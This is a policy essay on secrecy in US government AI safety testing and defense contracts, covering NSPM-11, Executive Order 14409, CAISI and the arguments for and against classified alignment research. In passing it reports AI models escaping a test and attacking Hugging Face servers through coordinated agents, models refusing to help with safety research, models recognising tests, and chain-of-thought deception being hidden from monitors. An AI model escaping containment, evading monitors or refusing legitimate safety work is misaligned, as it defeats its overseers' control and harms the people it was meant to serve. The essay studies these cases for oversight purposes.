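The Intercept had reason to think the document was final. It had asked only for executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version with the same number. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days afterward, the lawyer said the document wasn't the final version and the correct one would follow. OpenAI didn't provide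 the full contract either.

OpenAI may well be right, since government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. But its denial is broader than Bliss's. OpenAI said it had never agreed to the wording, while Bliss spoke only of active contracts, which leaves open what an earlier version contained. The government could settle the matter by releasing the relevant page of the signed contract unredacted. Neither side disputes that the Pentagon proposed the phrase.

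The February 27 amendment has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything below it. Readers can reasonably infer from the heading that OpenAI agreed to do some work of this kind, but not that the old definition is still there.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. OpenAI wrote in February that it was not supplying models with their guardrails off or without safety training. Both could be partly right, because a model can refuse far fewer military requests and still have had most of its safety training. For example, a military planner may need a model that will help choose targets for an air strike, which an ordinary chatbot won't do.

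CNAS raised the important question for safety research, whether behavior that defense models are permitted in authorized settings spreads elsewhere. A team that tests and refines Mission Models might find the answer. Every developer that sells a specialized model would want to know it, but the description of the team's work is among the text the government blacked out.

### No publication terms in the reported text

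None of the contract language that The Intercept reported or OpenAI published covers whether a lab may publish research from these projects. No reported clause requires Pentagon approval for a paper or protects a right to publish. There is also no report of a written determination that some of the work counts as fundamental research.

This is weak evidence that no such terms exist. Publication clauses are routine in government research contracts, reporters looking for surveillance and weapons terms might have overlooked one, and the hundreds of heavily redacted pages could easily contain one. The labs could settle the question by publishing that clause. OpenAI published its terms on weapons and surveillance within a day of signing a classified deployment contract, which shows that a company can release parts of one.

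Congress doesn't seem to know much more. In July 2026 Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had announced its deals with eight AI companies but released almost no contractual details and nothing meaningful about the limits on use. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *Business of Military AI* that even basic information is missing about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are.

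In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, OpenAI accepted that national security decisions may have to involve secrecy, and made it a priority to help oversight institutions keep up with AI. This could be useful, because a congressional committee or an inspector general can sometimes see what the public can't. But overseers who rely on the developer to explain its technology would be less independent than outside scrutiny requires.

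### What NSPM-11 asks of safety researchers

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, replacing the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not contain the word "alignment," but several of its clauses bear on safety research.

The memorandum requires agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that the system pursues given objectives, which is close to what most researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum puts the right emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability, and isn't a dramatic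 break with earlier policy.

This clause does not require secrecy. An agency could fund a university group to study steerability and let it publish everything, or it could give the same work to a contractor on a classified network. The clause also depends on Congress providing money. It shows that the government wants alignment research for its own purposes, but how each agency writes its grants and contracts will determine whether others can read the results.

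Another clause directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises in which a red team attacks a model, help with "personnel vetting" and do security research that companies can't do alone. The purpose is to stop theft and copying, so the research would mostly concern model weights and data centers and need not involve alignment.

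Personnel vetting could still affect safety teams. The memorandum doesn't specify whether vetting means formal clearances or just advice on background checks. If a lab used government vetting to decide who may work with its strongest models, a foreign alignment researcher could lose access to them, as can happen under export controls. The partnerships are voluntary, but a lab that wants government intelligence about hackers may feel some pressure to accept the vetting.

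The memorandum's clause on testing bears most directly on classification. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels." The White House then reviews the methods before publication, "where appropriate." This wording implies that some test methods will be classified and others made public. The memorandum allows the government to publish the general procedure and withhold the questions that would help an attacker, which would be sensible. It also allows an agency to tell a developer that its model failed without disclosing how the agency tested it.

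The text sets deadlines of 90 days, which fell on September 3, and 120 days, which fell on October 3.

| What the memorandum requires | Due in 2026 | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| An annex on sensitive national security issues | September 3 | Classified |
| A policy for governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | None stated |
| A roadmap for secure computing sites and an AI test range | September 3 | None stated |
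| Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | October 3 | None stated |
| Exchanges of data and models among agencies | October 3 | None stated |
| A joint strategy for managing AI risk | October 3 | Publication after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | October 3 | Publication after review, "where appropriate" |

By early December, neither the White House nor the agencies appeared to have announced finishing any of these. They may still have met the deadlines, because officials could have completed the annex without telling anyone, and the test methods and risk strategy had to go to the White House before publication. The lack of an announcement is more significant for the risk strategy, because under the memorandum it would normally be published.

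On October 20, the NSA (2026) and other agencies released guidance with ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. It is the closest thing to a public result of NSPM-11, though the agencies didn't present it as one. The guidance covers cases in which an AI agent does something with real effects that its user didn't intend, such as breaking into another system or moving sensitive data. It shows that the NSA is willing to publish safety advice on a sensitive subject when many organizations need it.

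### What Anthropic could see and change

NSPM-11 also limits what a lab can do after it hands over a model. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable from a commander's point of view, but it could delay safety fixes, because labs make them by modifying models and the safeguards around them. A lab that discovered a flaw in its commercial model could change that model the next day, while the military version might have to wait for approval.

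It is unclear how this fits with OpenAI's February agreement, under which the company keeps full discretion over its safeguards and updates its own classifiers. A minor update may not count as a material modification. If it does, either the agreement or the government's reading of the memorandum will have to change.

The same issue arises in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026, according to LexBlog, the Pentagon announced that it would put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts and wanted no limits on use beyond those in law. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the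 new term, and the company refused a day before the deadline.

If a contract forbids a use of the model, the lab can argue that it needs enough information to know whether that use is taking place. A customer whose contract allows any lawful use can answer that the government should judge what is lawful. OpenAI tries to avoid this dispute by running the models itself, so that its own systems can detect forbidden uses.

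Even with limits in its contract, Anthropic apparently saw little of how the military used Claude. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. This matters for research as well as accountability, because a lab that doesn't know whether anyone was using its model can't study how the model contributed to a mistake or tell other developers what to look for.

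The appeals court treated Anthropic's ability to change Claude as a reason to exclude the company. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorized functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A lab needs much the same access to find and fix misbehavior in a deployed model as it would need to sabotage the customer, so access that is more useful for safety may also look more threatening.

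The two courts that have ruled on Anthropic's supply chain risk label disagreed partly because they considered different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to a designation under a military procurement statute. In August she found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Washington case concerns a 2018 law on supply chain security. The appeals court there refused in April to suspend the label, reasoning that the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic lost that case in September and petitioned for a rehearing on October 13. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings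 that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A win would help Anthropic's business more than its research. The Pentagon could still decline to sign a contract on Anthropic's terms, and without a contract the company could not observe military deployments.

### Customer research and general research

Most of the work in these documents is research for a particular customer, such as refining Mission Models, scoring models on military benchmarks and testing systems before agencies rely on them. This work might never have existed without the defense contract, so keeping it secret doesn't necessarily take anything away from the public. The public does lose something when customer research produces a general lesson, such as how reducing refusals changes a model's other behavior, and nobody separates that lesson from the military details.

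Neither the readable contract text nor NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon control over a lab's general safety research, meaning the work it does on its own models for its own reasons. The documents affect this research indirectly, through the risk forecasts that labs share, the briefings that may influence what they build, and above all their staff. OpenAI did not say how many alignment researchers it planned to have cleared. Clearing three would barely affect its public research, but clearing most of the people who understand how its models fail in use could have a large effect, even though the government has claimed none of their earlier work.

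## What happens when the government tests frontier models in secret

Labs also let government officials test models that no agency has bought. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has tested new models under agreements with their developers. In June 2026, an executive order added a second program. It centers on a classified test, and the director of the NSA makes the main decision. Both programs are officially voluntary for companies.

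### CAISI's agreements and publications

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release and do joint research with the companies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

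Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn little about how well it could write one. These versions are also more dangerous than the released products, so there is a good case for guarding them closely.

The May agreements support testing in classified environments, meaning rooms and computers approved for secret material. Testers there can ask a model about a real weakness in a military network, or compare its answer with something only the government knows. NIST's announcement doesn't state how many evaluations took place in these environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models would go through classified testing, but NIST said only that the agreements make this possible.

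CAISI has published results on sensitive subjects before, mostly in reports on Chinese models. It judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included hacking scores for American models as a comparison. On one set of security problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46%. CAISI also published results from preliminary tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which it ran with the UK AI Security Institute, even though it had disabled safeguards on the American models for those tests.

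A government tester can publish a hacking score for a named American model, even if the model was tested with its safeguards off. These reports contain much less about what CAISI found when it tested American models before release.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had staff reporting to the White House, none of which requires classification.

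The center has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. This suggests that another agency leads the classified evaluations, and the executive order suggests that agency is the NSA.

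### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so developers may not know that their model has reached it until an official tells them.

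The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order doesn't list it among those the NSA must consult about a particular model.

A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the date those partners get the model. Some news reports instead describe them as the 30 days before public release, which comes later. The developer and the government choose the partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses before the model is widely available.

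Officials are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate." This clause matters most for safety research, and it lets the agencies decide almost entirely what to share and with whom. Classified assessments can't lawfully go to researchers without clearances, so the agencies would have to clear more researchers or write unclassified versions. A lab that learns only that its model crossed the threshold would know that the model is dangerous, but not which tasks the model did well or which safeguard would help.

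Finally, the order does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. That limit applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and the government has other ways to pressure companies. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to give Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took two models offline, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. Companies would probably keep both episodes in mind when deciding whether to volunteer a model.

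The Congressional Research Service says the program could have gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which would cover matters including confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, which policymakers expected to see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On August 3 the White House announced it had met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. An official told Axios that although the material was unclassified, the White House was not going to "broadcast" it to everyone.

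The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The visitors couldn't scan or photograph it. Companies were essentially relying on memory to follow it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

Some of the framework's contents leaked. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access.

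It isn't clear whether that limit includes a lab's own safety staff. If it does, they could lose up to a month with a model shortly before release, when it is most like the version the public will use. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible, which makes a conflict with the lab's own testing more likely.

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same executive order created. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies answer by September 30. The group wanted the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.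 It argued that each new model went through rules that nobody outside could examine in time.

The White House science office released the first 132 pages in mid-September. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that redactions covered nearly everything except the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Around the same time, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

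On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government did provide an index of the 30 documents, which total 60 pages, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes that index.

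| Withheld record | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and privilege for internal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Privilege for internal advice |
| 28 messages to labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The first row is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the official had described the framework as unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a request if a senior official takes part in the decision. It's also possible that only some passages are classified, or that the official was being imprecise. The government's letter refers to "grave damage" from disclosure, which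 isn't the standard for any of the three classification levels.

When Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework, the government pointed to a draft of an executive order. The index lists no terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of November 6, and there appears to have been none by early December.

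### Reasons for the secrecy, and the critics

The White House has given no public reason for withholding the framework beyond its legal claims, but there are good reasons to keep parts of the program secret. A Semafor column argues that the real purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help the NSA, which both attacks and defends networks. If a new model finds a way into a widely used router, the agency may want to exploit the flaw or have it fixed before anyone else hears about it. If a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities leaked, attackers could use it as a list of targets, and developers could train their models on it.

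These reasons justify withholding test questions, answers and some results. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a seven-page document about how companies submit models, unless it contains details of the tests. Whether to name the trusted partners is harder to decide, because a list would show hackers which organizations hold an unreleased model but would also let excluded companies ask why they were left out.

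People with opposing views on regulation have criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary, Forlini reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that only tech companies know what is in the rulebook, according to Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

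Protect Democracy's best example of the benefits of openness is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report explaining why its safeguards had failed. The same day, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Every other developer could read both reports within about six weeks of the incident.

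Protect Democracy argues that evaluators now working on this failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it, or whether their fixes conflict with undisclosed federal requirements. The first claim seems right. But the openness in this case depended on OpenAI, which invited the evaluators and could have said much less. The framework wouldn't change that because, according to the September report by Axios, it has no process for publicly reporting incidents a model causes before release.

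### Nuclear safeguards

The rules on Restricted Data bar a lab from building, on its own, a full test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the results in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025).

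NNSA experts first probed Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that they could share with Anthropic's technical staff. The indicators distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactor physics. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags the worrying ones. Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, so the NNSA didn't need to see users' conversations.

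In that preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. When Anthropic used the classifier on actual Claude traffic, however, it flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second automated review then cleared.

The government kept the weapons knowledge, and Anthropic got a working safeguard whose general design it could share with other companies. The main weakness is that outsiders can't check whether the indicators are the right ones. They have to trust the NNSA, though the NNSA, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell the model.

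### Capability tests and alignment tests

The NSA's benchmark and the NNSA's tests both measure dangerous capability, or what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. An alignment test measures what the model itself tends to do, such as whether it lies to its users or sabotages their work. However good or bad a model is at hacking, its skill doesn't show whether it would try to attack something without permission.

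Most of the secrecy so far covers capability tests. Executive Order 14409 classifies the cyber benchmarking process, and nuclear weapons information was secret long before AI companies existed. Some of CAISI's tests in classified settings may have produced classified results. No public order classifies alignment testing as a subject, though NSPM-11 allows for classified methods of testing military and intelligence systems, which could include alignment tests. The Congressional Research Service sees the June order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, toward protecting AI and other systems from attack. The government may therefore produce fewer alignment findings, secret or public.

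The two kinds of test can overlap. The models that broke into Hugging Face needed hacking skill to succeed, but they also had to attempt something nobody had authorized. If a covered model tried to escape from a test network during the NSA's benchmark, other developers would want to know about the attempt, even without learning which vulnerability it used. But an official would first have to separate information about the attempt from details of the vulnerability.

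A government security body can publish alignment findings about named models, as the UK AI Security Institute has done. The institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and also studies how they behave. In its *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers had four leading models act as coding assistants inside a simulated AI lab and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns such as being involved in their own training.

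The researchers also checked whether the models detected that they were being tested. The pre-release Opus model's output mentioned the possibility less often than Sonnet's did, but both models could tell test scenarios from real use when asked. Finding no sabotage in a limited set of scenarios is fairly weak reassurance, particularly if a model can recognize them as tests. Other researchers can judge how weak it is because the institute published its methods. The NSA would find it harder to publish its methods because it also uses cyber capabilities against foreign targets, which is a reason to have a civilian body do the alignment tests.

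The American framework could still affect the British work. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and that Britain did not respond to requests for comment. If American labs could share covered models before release only with Washington and its chosen partners, and Britain was not among them, the institute would lose its early access. Alignment findings it might have published before a model's release would then come later or not at all, even though nobody had classified them.

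## Arguments for and against secret safety research

Most of the government's secrecy about AI testing so far covers dangerous capabilities. Most arguments for and against extending it to alignment and interpretability are about AI research as a whole, and some of them apply poorly to safety research.

### Arguments for secrecy

Methods that make a model safer often make it more useful too, so publishing them could strengthen the hostile governments that secrecy is meant to hold back. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly as alignment research, and it later made chatbots good enough to sell. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) cites an interpretability method that improved results on a standard test of truthfulness by 18%. CNAS expects that as models become more capable, lack of trust will limit their use more than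 lack of skill. If so, a successful alignment method would let China's military give its models tasks that it now keeps from them.

The best reply to the case for secrecy is that China's military is already looking to use language models in its command and intelligence systems, and other countries would also suffer if those models misbehaved in a crisis. If a rival will deploy them anyway, the United States is better off when the models do what their operators intend. But if fear of misbehavior is the main thing holding the rival back, publishing the method removes a useful obstacle, and outsiders don't know which is the case.

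Another argument for keeping test questions secret is that published questions end up in training data, and a model trained on them can score well without having the property the test is supposed to measure.

That argument justifies hiding the test questions, which a private company or university can do without classifying anything. Hiding them also doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test by its style. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A secret test can mislead in the same way, and fewer people would be able to notice.

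The argument about safeguards is more worrying, because attackers can learn from a paper where a safeguard fails. If the developer can't fix the problem quickly, attackers have time to exploit it. Even a description of a working safeguard can help them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. When the researchers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could do the same.

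One argument against secrecy is that attackers can look for weaknesses themselves, while customers can't protect themselves from weaknesses they don't know about. As François and colleagues note, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has said that security specialists generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers. How well this applies to AI depends on who can fix the weakness. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can update a safeguard for every user at once and then publish, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

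The last argument for secrecy is that it allows candor. A lab that publishes a serious failure gives competitors, reporters and people suing it something to use against it. In a secure room, the lab can tell officials about the failure with less fear, and they can tell the lab what foreign hackers are attempting. If both sides learn more this way, some safety research will go better in secret. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA's help supports this, because the government's experts could not have explained in public everything they were looking for.

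However, the officials present may also be the lab's customers, and a lab with a contract at stake has reason to hide failures from them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor reading that reasoning can sometimes catch a plan to deceive. According to CNAS, if government buyers penalize models for such passages, developers may train the models to stop writing them, which could hide the deception without removing it. Candor also requires only confidentiality, which an ordinary nondisclosure agreement can provide.

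### Arguments against secrecy

Researchers can easily fool themselves about safety. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) points out that developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking distorts their beliefs about safety more. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that safety researchers have to show that something harmful won't happen, which is harder than showing that a system can do a task. If outsiders catch errors that insiders miss, then secrecy that excludes most outsiders will leave more errors uncorrected.

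The best reply is that publishing a paper doesn't mean anyone will check it. In a pilot study of ten published alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, because one person coded a very small sample, and the true share could be as high as 28% based on the study's confidence interval. A paper also can't cite a replication done after it was published. Still, secret research with paid reviewers might get more checking than a published paper that few people read closely.

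Secrecy also limits who can use a safety method. Any developer with enough computing power, in any country, could build a dangerous model, and a safety method protects people only if that developer knows about it. Even a good method would therefore leave much of the risk in place if it were kept secret. By contrast, researchers anywhere can use Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released openly. It is a set of tools that split the internal activity of the company's Gemma 2 models into parts that people can try to interpret.

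Supporters of secrecy can answer that the government could pass a method privately to the labs that need it. This could work for American labs with cleared staff, but it would work badly for Chinese labs, which would have little reason to trust a method without seeing the evidence for it. Rivals might also discover the method themselves, but perhaps only after an accident. Governments already cooperate on open safety evidence to some extent. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the report by Bengio and colleagues, and the published list includes China but not the United States.

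Secrecy may also hide a conflict of interest when an agency tests AI models it plans to use. An agency that has promised to adopt AI quickly has a reason to pass the models it tests, and if the tests are secret, nobody without a stake can see that it set the standard too low. It could approve an unsafe model in good faith. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That view may be reasonable for a military, but it is a poor fit for the job of judging whether models are safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the testing program under Executive Order 14409 because the NSA director helps set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

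In the military's defense, developers that test their own models also have a conflict of interest, and the military's own people suffer when its systems fail. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS says that incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software. But engineers can't trace the rules in a neural network as they can in conventional software, so the military's record with missiles is only partly reassuring.

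Finally, legislators and voters have to decide how far to trust AI systems. If the evidence for a safety claim is secret and the people making the claim benefit when others believe it, the public has no good way to judge it. Few voters could follow an interpretability paper anyway, so they rely on experts, and a congressional committee or an inspector general can hire experts with clearances. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, doubts that the government's existing auditors have the technical knowledge to examine an advanced AI project. When research is open, experts can also disagree about it in public, which is often how everyone else learns that a claim is weak.

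### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote his paper when leading labs were publishing much of their research. He asked whether even more openness would be good in the long run. He treated openness about code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices, and considered how they affect two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and making sure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

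Bostrom worries mainly about sharing code and science. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race between them becomes closer, and the leader may be unable to slow down. For example, if a control method needs six months of extra work after the rest of a system is finished, a lab that is a year ahead can do that work and still be first, but a lab that is one month ahead would have to give up its lead, perhaps to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

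Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good," at least if it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He also wants outside researchers to contribute to safety work where they can do so without learning too much sensitive information. His paper therefore supports secrecy about some capability research and openness about safety research, provided that labs can separate the two.

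Safety findings can often be separated from the technical details a lab wants to keep secret. An interpretability paper may reveal details of a model's design, but researchers can usually remove those details or repeat the experiment on an older model. Separation is harder when a safety method is designed for a new training technique, because describing how to supervise the technique may require describing the technique itself. Bostrom's condition is most likely to fail for safety papers of this kind.

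Bostrom also argues that if advanced AI is far off, openness about code and science has little downside now, because anything a lab publishes will have spread widely by the time it matters. A lab could publish early and stop later, although it couldn't then credibly promise to share advanced AI. This argument is much weaker now that many people in the industry expect AI to match human abilities before 2030. It doesn't apply to safety techniques, which developers will need most when their systems are most powerful.

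Bostrom calls his analysis preliminary. It relies on reasoning about incentives and contains no data on how labs behaved when they became more open or more secretive.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the narrower question of whether publishing a piece of research helps people who want to misuse AI more than it helps people trying to stop them. They set aside the general benefits of open science.

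Their framework begins with what attackers could do without the publication. If attackers could easily discover the same thing or learn it from one another, publishing it does little harm. They also have to be able to understand and use the research. Those who gain the most are in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to apply the research but not to do it themselves. For a given paper, a top intelligence agency may be above this zone and a casual criminal below it.

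The same questions apply to defenders, but one also has to ask how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Software vulnerabilities do well on these tests, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Centrifuge designs do even worse, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone design shelters against nuclear weapons. The authors think that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar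 voice on the telephone, and that these are on average harder to fix than software. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

They were thinking mainly of research on fake text and fake voices, and their framework gives different answers for different kinds of safety research.

The case for publishing is strong for an alignment method, such as the training technique that stops cheating on tasks from developing into wider sabotage. Someone who wants a harmful model gains only a little from it, perhaps a model that follows harmful instructions more reliably. The defenders are other developers, who are few in number, can understand the paper, and can use the method in their next training run. The main danger is an accident caused by a careless developer, and Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework can cover such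 cases too. A careless developer who reads the paper will probably build a safer model, though the developer might also become overconfident.

Whether to publish an interpretability tool is less clear, because people could also use it to find and remove a model's refusals. An attacker needs direct access to the model's internals to do this, so open-weight models are the most exposed. A government could probably build such a tool itself, so publication would mainly help skilled amateurs and small groups, who could use the tool but might struggle to build it. But they can already strip the safeguards from open-weight models by retraining them, which reduces the extra harm from publication. Safety researchers would gain a lot from the tool, since they have few ways to check what a model is doing internally. A lab could reasonably publish the method and its general results while withholding ready-made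 code for removing refusals, because code helps less skilled attackers the most.

The case for withholding is strongest for a dangerous-capability test, such as one that asks a model how to make a pathogen more deadly. The answer key may contain knowledge that attackers lack and few could work out themselves, and some viruses have no vaccine. Only the people who run the tests need the questions, and the government can reach them privately. The case for withholding the overall result is weaker. If a commercial model passes a dangerous threshold, hospitals and other labs may need to prepare, and attackers could learn much the same thing by trying the model.

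### Eight cleared reviewers or a hundred open ones

The argument about undetected errors depends on how many people check a piece of research and how differently they think. The following example and its numbers are invented.

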